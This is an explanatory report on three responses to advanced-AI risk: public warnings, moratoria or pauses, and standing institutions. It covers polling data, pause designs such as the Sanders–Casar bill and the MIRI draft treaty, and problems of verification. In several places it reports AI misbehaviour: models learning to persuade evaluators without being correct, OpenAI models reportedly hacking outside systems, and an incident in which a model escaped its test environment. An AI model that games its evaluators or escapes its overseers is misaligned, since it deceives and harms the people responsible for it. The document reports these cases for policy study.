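# Public warning, moratoria and standing institutions as responses to advanced AI risk

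## What are the three strategies, and what are they meant to prevent?

Many AI researchers, company heads and officials think that highly capable AI systems could cause very large-scale harm, through their own behaviour or through human misuse. Most of the responses they have proposed fall into three groups. Public warning aims to make citizens, experts and officials aware of the danger and willing to act on it. A moratorium temporarily halts some part of AI development. A standing institution, such as a regulator or an inspectorate, sets rules for developers and enforces them year after year. Campaigners often ask for all three, which makes it easy to lose track of which one is supposed to prevent the harm.

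### The systems at issue

A frontier model is an AI system at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so a frontier model from 2023 is unremarkable now. Few companies can afford to build one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries, put the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if it kept growing at that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

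Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers can estimate it before training starts, which makes it convenient for lawmakers, and some rules already use a compute threshold to decide which models need extra precautions. But it is a rough guide to danger, because developers now also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which training compute doesn't include.

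Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train a model on examples and feedback instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and it may learn something other than what they meant. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, feedback on answers made models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make them correct more often.

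Alignment is also different from control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that developers might also keep control of a badly aligned one if their other safeguards are good enough.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all intellectual work. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. A US official who uses the term may therefore mean any AI.

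The last term, recursive self-improvement, means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. It matters because if each generation of models shortens the wait for the next, people have less time to test one before its successor arrives.

### The dangers

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this would require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability against people's intentions, and are deployed with the access they need to do harm. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

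The evidence does not settle this. Both that report, in February 2026, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), in August, judged that current systems were not capable enough to escape control, but that evidence of behaviour that undermines control was growing. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies on how well each measured what it set out to measure and how far its results would carry over to real use. They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is not an estimate of its probability. The grade was low mainly because the experiments took place in artificial settings. The studies covered models only up to mid-2025, and Basu has since reported OpenAI models hacking outside systems. Such an incident is not loss of control as long as the developer can still shut the system down, but it did not happen in a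 laboratory exercise. Better evidence may also be hard to get, because Uuk and colleagues doubt that anyone could responsibly run a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities.

Catastrophic misuse occurs when a person uses an AI model to do great harm, and it can happen even if the model itself does not misbehave. Cyberattacks are the best documented case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, criminals and state-linked groups already use AI for them, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Biological weapons are more frightening, but the risk is less certain. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is unclear how far physical obstacles, such as getting hold of materials, would still stop those novices.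 In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei argued in mid-2026 that the cyber danger was now beyond doubt and that biological risks might soon follow. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so he has both inside knowledge and a commercial stake.

A race that weakens caution does harm indirectly, by making the other two dangers more likely. A company that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and if something goes wrong, much of the damage falls on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Governments face a similar choice when they see AI as a source of economic and military strength. People who agree that there is a race disagree about how to respond. Some conclude that everyone must slow down together. Others conclude that the more careful side must stay ahead, which is why Amodei wants democracies to keep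 advanced chips away from their adversaries.

### What each strategy changes

The simplest way to tell the strategies apart is to imagine that a measure succeeds completely while everything else stays the same, and see what has changed.

A successful warning changes what people believe about AI and how much weight they give it against other issues when they vote, campaign or legislate. Political scientists call this weight salience. A voter may agree that AI is dangerous and still choose a candidate on the price of food. A warning does not itself change which models companies train or which chips they use, so it lowers risk only by moving someone who has the power to act. That person may be a legislator, an engineer at an AI company or a minister's adviser, and warning a few hundred such people is a very different undertaking from warning the public.

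A moratorium, or pause, is a temporary halt to a defined activity, with some rule or decision for ending it. A moratorium on training runs succeeds if the runs stop, even if nobody's beliefs change. It differs from a slowdown, which only reduces the pace, and from a ban, which has no planned end, although a later government may lift it. A conditional pause starts only if a specified danger sign appears, such as a model that can copy itself to new computers without help, and ends only when the developer produces specified safety evidence. A halt gives people time but does not make any system safer by itself, so its benefit depends on how they use that time.

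An effort to build a standing institution can succeed without slowing AI development. It changes who can find out what is happening inside a company, who can decide what to do about it, and who can enforce the decision. At present, developers hold most of that power. They know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, and they often have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell. A standing institution moves some of this knowledge and authority to a body with its own staff, powers and procedures, which continues to operate after its founders have moved on. The body may be national or international, and its rules may be strict or weak.

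### Four borderline cases

An open letter that demands a pause, like the 2023 letter that asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, is a warning rather than a moratorium, because publishing it does not itself stop any training runs. If some signatories run laboratories and stop their own work, their decision is a moratorium, though the letter is still a warning.

A company's promise to stop at a danger threshold is harder to classify. Anthropic made one in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as resting on if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of capability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards, and if it could not do so in time, it would pause development and deployment. Formally, this is a conditional pause with one participant, but Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran the tests, judged the results and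 could rewrite the policy. Williams and Freund also note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, from the second version on, an escape clause in a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but kept its existing safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund report a second reason, which is more relevant to the design of pauses: a company that must stop when it crosses a line has a motive not to notice that it has. The promise was a moratorium with no institution to enforce it. It might also have worked as a warning if it had ever come into force. Williams and Freund think an actual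 pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously, and that publishing a report that admits to high risk while still shipping the product would not get the same reaction.

A law that forbids anyone to train a large model without a licence is better counted as an institution than as a moratorium, even though it halts some training when it takes effect, because a developer that meets the standard may carry on and the licensing office remains in place to judge later models. Amodei has proposed something close to this, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and the government could block the deployment of any model that failed. This would not in itself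 stop anyone from training a bigger model.

A licensing law counts as a moratorium if no developer can meet its standard. Anthropic cites a report on protecting models from theft, in which the research organisation RAND concluded that the highest of its security levels is "currently not possible". No developer could get a licence under a law that required that level, so the law would be a moratorium in effect until security improved or somebody relaxed the rule.

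Another arrangement is a voluntary accord with auditors, such as the one-page White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Basu quotes Trump calling it "morally binding". The signatories are to have outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An institution redistributes three powers: finding things out, deciding and enforcing. Auditors can do the first, but the accord leaves the other two largely with the companies. It is best described as a partial institution, which could become a full one if a law gave somebody the power to act on a bad audit.

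### Yardsticks for comparing them

Seven yardsticks make it possible to compare measures as unlike as a documentary film and a treaty.

- Speed of effect is the time between adopting a measure and any change in what developers do. The best AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years.
- Coverage is the share of the relevant actors that a measure reaches. For frontier models the list is short: nearly nine in ten of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States or China. For misuse it is much longer, since it includes anyone who can get hold of a capable model.
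- Durability is how well a measure survives a change of government, of management or of public mood. Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted about two years and five months.
- Reversibility is how easily people can undo a measure that turns out to be a mistake. It tends to trade off against durability. A company can revise a voluntary policy in an afternoon, and a legislature cannot do that with a statute.
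- Information required is what somebody has to know for the measure to work. A general warning requires little. A conditional pause requires a test that reliably detects the danger sign.
- Cost if the danger proves small is what society gives up for nothing. If AI is about to speed up medical research, as Amodei and many others expect, a needless halt delays treatments.
- Typical way of failing is how a measure goes wrong when it does. Some failures are public, such as a bill that loses a vote. Others are easy to miss, such as an inspectorate that keeps its offices and stops finding anything.

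Two of these, information and cost, conflict with each other. Policymakers who act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evidence dilemma. Amodei cites the older, related Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are often hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily.

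Anthropic ran into the problem when assessing the risk that its models could help people make biological weapons. The models began to pass most of the quick, easy tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic then supported a large laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

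## Does public warning change what people believe and what governments do?

A public warning, if it works, usually works in stages. The message has to reach people, some of them have to believe it, and the danger has to matter enough to them that they vote or campaign differently. If many people do that, politicians come under pressure, which may or may not change a decision. Researchers have mostly studied the belief stage, because it is easy to show people a video and ask what they think afterwards. Most warnings about AI seem to fail at a later stage.

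### From message to decision

Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign has an 80% chance of reaching a large audience and, if it does, a 60% chance of persuading most of it. There is then a 10% chance that the persuaded people treat AI as a priority, a 50% chance that this puts real pressure on legislators, and a 30% chance that the pressure changes a law. The chance that the campaign changes a law is the product of these numbers, 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.7%.

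If better films made the first two stages certain, the overall chance of success would rise only to 1.5%. If the campaigners kept their old films but raised the chance at the priority stage from 10% to 50%, it would rise to 3.6%. As long as the priority stage, the weakest, stays at 10%, the overall chance cannot exceed 10%.

Some warnings are aimed at persuading a minister directly, which skips the stages of public priority and pressure. In this example, that gives 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 14%. The 0.3 is probably too high, since a minister without public support has less room to act, but even at 0.1 the result is about 5%. The drawback of this route is that elites and institutions decide issues voters care little about, which Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) expect to favour the technology lobby in the United States. They use this to argue for mobilising the public in *From Catastrophic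 to Concrete*, a Seismic Foundation paper.

In 2021 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that warns about threats to human survival, placed two articles in national newspapers with a claimed readership of 1.2 million. Its *Results and 2022 targets* cites research that 15–20% of readers change their opinion after reading an opinion article, and that about half of those changes last. These figures would imply 90,000 to 120,000 lasting changes of opinion. The true number must be much lower, because most newspaper readers do not read every article.

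The group's founder, Otto, later listed about ten articles in leading Dutch newspapers, a sold-out debate and a passed parliamentary motion among its results. On a small scale, these results run from public warning to parliamentary action. But it is hard to know how much the articles contributed to the motion, and motions in the Dutch parliament do not bind the government.

### What the best-known warnings asked for

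In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not call for any specific policy, so the company heads could sign it and continue training frontier models.

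The October 2025 statement was much more specific. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the six-month pause letter of 2023, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The heads of the three companies did not sign.

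Trippenbach and colleagues think the 2023 statement probably got more attention than any earlier warning, but they see little strong evidence that it made the public more interested in regulating AI. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after it. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Search data is a crude measure, since people can be persuaded of something without looking it up, but it does suggest that few of those who were persuaded acted on it.

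### What experiments have found

*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, written by Alexia Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory, reports ten surveys she ran in 2023, each with 50 American or Dutch participants. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Both times, participants also ranked events that might cause extinction, and on average 40% of them moved AI up the list or added it the second time. The share ranged from 26% to 64% across the surveys, though some of that spread is probably chance because each survey had only 50 people.

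The study had no control group, so the rise may be partly an artefact. People who are asked the same question before and after a video about AI and extinction can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. The participants came from Prolific, a paid-survey website, and one commenter pointed out that its users are unusually liberal and well educated. Georgiadis did not measure how long the change lasted.

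The group has also tracked awareness over time, which avoids the guessing problem. It asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, without mentioning AI, and counted how many named AI. Otto reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that the share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Otto calls the method rough, and some answers were plainly not serious, but the share more than tripled. Nobody can separate the effect of deliberate warnings from that of using ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, or from ordinary news about AI.

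Belief in a danger and support for a remedy depend on different things. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation that tested different emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear and the credibility of the message did most to raise people's estimate of the danger. Conveying that regulation could work seemed to matter even more for support for regulation. Otto noted that the study used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could explain the result. In a smaller pilot study by Wilson, a three-minute explainer made 52% of readers moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks and 56% of them more supportive of federal regulation.

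Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would get people to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using maximum difference scaling. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, and they did this 15 times. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among 18–24-year-olds.

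They explain this with three psychological tendencies: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three are plausible, but the survey did not test any of them. The method also ranks messages only against each other, so a message can come last out of six themes and still persuade people, as Georgiadis's results suggest. Someone who picks a message as compelling also may not contact a representative. Participants in the paper's own focus groups, for example, cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

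A real incident may do more than any change of wording to make extinction messages persuasive. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of liberals and conservatives, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The first version relied on warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives were unmoved. The second version replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), this had a "sizable persuasive effect", and participants stopped dismissing the future dangers as scaremongering. The result is promising but needs proper testing, because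 the groups were small and the second script differed in other ways too, such as openly admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction.

### What the polls of September 2026 measured

Several organisations polled Americans in the weeks after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. The most careful poll was by AP-NORC, a joint project of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. It surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) reports that 27% answered "about right".

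The share of Americans who say AI is advancing too quickly was about the same before the warnings as in the September AP-NORC poll, so the warnings may not explain it. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts it at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. The questions were not identical, and 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost nobody in the AP-NORC poll did. If anything, that difference should have made the September number higher. Other measures had also moved before September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that the share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% in February and March to 68% in June and July, though the rise could be sampling error. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes towards AI had cooled after two years of improvement.

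The flat total may hide opposite shifts in the two parties. At the end of May, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, AP-NORC found 76% and 54%, widening the gap from 5 points to 22. Between the two polls, Trump dismissed the warnings about extinction. Different pollsters and question wordings may account for some of the change, and part of it had begun earlier. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while overall confidence stayed at 46%. If that trend continues, a warning could gain as many supporters in one party as it loses in the other.

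Poll answers about pausing AI vary far more than answers about the pace of its development, mostly because polls offer different alternatives to a pause. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters whether they supported or opposed the bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. The firm released the results on 9 September, as reported in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

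Politico's poll, which the firm Public First ran online among 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, offered two positions on AI development and included an argument for each. One was that AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce risks. The other was that development should continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results.

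*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, reports the most useful test because it compared a ban on systems more powerful than today's with different alternatives in the same poll. The institute asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June to choose between pairs of policies. The ban easily beat having no rules but lost badly to mandatory safety standards.

| Poll | Choice offered | For the halt | For the alternative |
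|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Support or oppose a pause and a superintelligence ban | 68% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% | 31% |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

So a campaigner can truthfully report that two thirds of voters want a pause, and an opponent that only a fifth do. Many respondents seem to want someone in charge of AI, and to accept a halt when the only alternative is having no one in charge. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, fits this reading. Its headline finding was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Answers also depended on the alternative when the AI Policy Institute asked about local data centres, the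 large buildings full of chips that run AI. Support for banning one was 57% if the alternative was a data centre under no AI-specific rules, and 38% if it was one with safeguards.

Poll sponsors can get the answer they want without falsifying anything, because they choose the question. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a halt, found that just under two thirds of respondents favoured an immediate pause until developers prove safety. The AI Policy Institute's headline was that voters prefer mandatory standards. But general support for caution does not depend much on who asks. In May, Fox News (2026) found that 77% of voters considered AI regulation extremely or very urgent. In December 2025, Fox News asked people to choose between developing AI carefully and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, even though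 the question included the main argument for speed.

Wording can change which age group looks most worried. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. AP-NORC asked about speed instead and found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60.

### Agreement without salience

These polls measure agreement, but not how important the issue is to respondents. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June, that measured both. It found that 27% thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Overall, 25% of the voters polled thought extinction was probable but did not list AI among their top two issues.

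By subtraction, only about 2% of respondents both expected extinction and treated AI as a top issue. That is roughly one in thirteen of the 27% who expected extinction, against one in eighteen of everyone else, and the difference may only reflect rounding in the published figures. If believing that AI will probably kill everyone barely affects how voters rank the issue, a warning campaign that persuades more people of the danger will not do much by itself. The poll predates the events of September, so the 6% who treated AI as a top issue may have grown since.

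Voters may rank AI low because they believe no candidate would handle it any differently. Labow reports that 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Sanders seemed to recognise the problem in September, when he said that "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, 2026). In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 74% of voters said AI would become more important politically.

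Trippenbach and colleagues recommend raising the salience of AI by linking it to issues that voters already care about, using jobs and children. Local opposition to data centres in 2026 is an unplanned test of this approach. Common Dreams describes that opposition as a dominant issue of the election season. William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan partly by campaigning on data centres, and then called for a pause on both data centres and AI models.

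Campaigners who draw on public anger about other AI issues may get action only on those issues. A town that objects to a data centre's noise and electricity use will be satisfied if the company builds it somewhere else, and parents who worry about chatbots may get an age limit. Neither outcome would restrict the training of frontier models. In the Engagious tests, however, participants supported the same six measures, including government testing of AI systems and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This suggests that campaigners can win support for some safety rules without first persuading people that AI could cause extinction, though winning support for a halt to frontier training this way is harder.

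### Why attention comes and goes

Political scientists have three well-known accounts of how public attention turns into policy, all older than modern AI. Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first, experts worry about a problem that the public has not noticed. Then something causes public alarm and enthusiasm for solving the problem quickly. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest then fades and another issue takes its place, though the underlying problem may be as bad as before.

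The years after 2023 fit this fairly well. Wilson observed that existential risk from AI mostly dropped out of the major media after the excitement over ChatGPT and the extinction statement, even though AI kept improving. Downs also said that the organisations and programmes governments set up while people are alarmed usually outlast the alarm. On this account, campaigners should use a burst of attention quickly, to set up something that can work without it.

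In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon emphasized what has to be ready when attention arrives. He distinguished between problems that officials have noticed, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. The three develop largely independently. When they line up, a policy window opens, often briefly, and somebody has to attach a finished proposal to the current problem before it closes.

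This explains how a successful warning can achieve nothing. In 2023 a pause suddenly became a respectable topic, but Otto complained that there was "basically one paper" on how to regulate one. By September 2026 there was a written policy to go with the problem in the news. Sanders and Casar had announced their proposal about a week before Coxon resigned, and they unveiled the bill on 23 September (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). The politics were less favourable, because the president opposed a slowdown.

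Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies the events that open such windows, which he calls focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and the public and policymakers learn about them at almost the same time. After an oil spill, for example, groups that have warned about tankers for years get a chance to be heard, and oil companies can no longer keep the subject quiet.

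The Hugging Face incident had most of these features and still fell short, at least at first. Most participants in the Engagious groups had not heard of it, and many were horrified when they did. The teenage suicides of 2025 prompted far more searches for AI regulation, perhaps because any parent could imagine them. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, one discussant worried that only a crisis would make AI more salient. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that the columnist Timothy Garton Ash doubts that even a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima would be enough. It argues that he overlooks how far public opinion is already ahead of the debate.

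People can also interpret the same disaster differently. If terrorists used an AI model to attack a power grid, some people would blame the model's developer, some would blame the terrorists, and others would conclude that the country needs stronger AI to defend itself. Earlier warnings may matter most after a disaster, because they give people a ready interpretation of what happened.

### How warnings can backfire

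Some people who want AI development to slow down fear that a partly successful warning would be worse than none. While a government pays little attention to advanced AI, ordinary worries about jobs or children can still lead to rules that slow companies down. Once officials grasp how powerful the technology might become, they may decide that their country has to build it first, and see a rival state, rather than the AI, as the threat. Proponents of this argument call this middle stage the "valley of doom". Officials have a reason to restrain everyone, including themselves, only if they go further and conclude that nobody could control such a system.

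There is little sign that warnings make the public more supportive of an AI race. In the Existential Risk Observatory's experiment, support for military involvement in AI did not rise after people saw the warnings. Some of the conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that nothing would bind China if the US regulated itself, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. However, the argument is mainly about officials, so polls of ordinary citizens cannot refute it. Trump has opposed a slowdown because he says it would give China an advantage. Warnings probably did not give him the idea, since his administration had already put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan in July 2025. Warning that AI will decide who rules the world still invites a race, so it is safer to warn that AI's own makers cannot reliably control it, which gives governments much less reason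 to want it first.

A second worry is that people will stop listening if predictions fail. Coxon said many colleagues privately feared that superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade". If 2030 arrives and everyone is still alive, critics will quote that. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10%, and added that the risk from present models is low. Even at 15%, survival is by far the most likely outcome, so it would not show that the estimate was wrong. Few listeners will reason this way, though, and a warning that prevents a disaster will also look like a false alarm. People who issue warnings can partly protect their credibility by also predicting smaller things that can be checked sooner, such as a model escaping a test environment. There is little direct evidence on how quickly failed predictions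 about AI reduce trust.

Warnings can also breed fatalism. Ron Theusch, a truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press for the article in Fortune, mentioned the film *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Distrust of government makes this worse, and CBS News (2026) found in May that most Americans doubted government would make sure AI is used appropriately. But people who are resigned to the technology can still support controlling it. The Future of Life Institute's respondents saw the development of advanced AI as inevitable, yet supported strong safeguards. The Oxford dissertation suggests countering fatalism by telling people what could be done and why it would work, as well as what could go wrong. This is harder for a campaign without a specific proposal.

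People have reason to be suspicious when companies warn about their own AI, because the warning also advertises how powerful the product is, and the company may hope for rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Trippenbach and colleagues found that across five countries, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Warnings from companies with such a motive may still be true, and company heads know things about their models that outsiders do not. But credibility was one of the two main influences on perceived risk in the Oxford study, so it makes sense to choose messengers who gain less from being believed, such as independent scientists or employees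 who have given up their jobs.

People who hear about extinction risk from AI apparently remain just as concerned about harms that AI is already doing, such as discrimination by biased software. Critics have long argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms, but Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* and found no such effect, which makes the objection much weaker.

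## What would a pause stop, and how could compliance be checked?

Proposals to slow AI down include both halting frontier training for decades and having companies wait 60 days before using a new model for research. The details of a proposal determine what developers have to give up, when they may start again, and whether anyone could tell if a company or a country was cheating. Verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, is far easier for some kinds of halt than for others.

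### Five designs

The best-known designs for a pause are the six-month pause in the open letter of March 2023, the conditional pause, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the bill by Sanders and Casar, and a legal waiting period that Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026. MIRI is a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction.

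| Design | What stops | Who must comply | What starts it | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | Voluntary agreement or, failing that, a government order | The passing of at least six months | Laboratories or governments |
| Conditional pause | Further increases in capability | Developers under the rule | A danger sign in a test | Evidence of safety | Whoever judges the test |
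| MIRI draft | Training above a compute limit, and research towards superintelligence | Member states and everyone in them | The treaty's entry into force | Confidence that superintelligence would be safe, possibly decades later | The US and China jointly |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Advanced AI development for a time, and superintelligence permanently | Anyone under US law | Enactment | For the pause, a working agency with rules | Congress, then the agency |
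| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Companies at or near the frontier | Completion of a significantly more capable model | The passing of 60 to 90 days | Legislators |

The 2023 letter called on laboratories to pause publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, the same month. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but he said this to correct an earlier version of the letter, not to comply with it.

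Even a willing company would have had trouble complying. OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, and a rival could not know in advance whether its own next model would be more powerful than GPT-4. The letter also asked laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, but did not make resuming training depend on them.

A conditional pause starts when a model meets a test for danger, rather than on a set date. For example, a developer might have to stop once its model completes 80% of the steps needed to copy itself 80% of the time. Supporters like this design partly because nobody has to stop anything they are doing now, and because most people can agree that a developer should not build a system that looks very dangerous. An immediate pause is easier to explain, though, and gives companies fewer details to manipulate.

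In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains the MIRI draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues object that a pause that waits for a danger sign may come too late, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. It would also make inspection harder, because once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as what they train. Setting the trigger very low would help, but developers would then often have to stop for harmless models, as Anthropic's inconclusive tests for biological weapons suggest.

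Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

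Development of other advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules and review procedures. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The pause would therefore end when the agency was ready, whether or not researchers had learned to make AI safe. A government could shorten the pause by setting up the agency quickly with weak rules, or prolong it for years by delaying the agency.

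It is unclear which systems the permanent ban would cover. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. That objection has some force, because current models do much mathematical and programming work as well as specialists, and under the sponsors' summary a system only has to match humans to be banned. Cappelletti describes a higher threshold, that of exceeding human ability. Under either wording, inspectors would have to establish what a system can do, and they can't test a system before it is built.

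### How a waiting period would slow research

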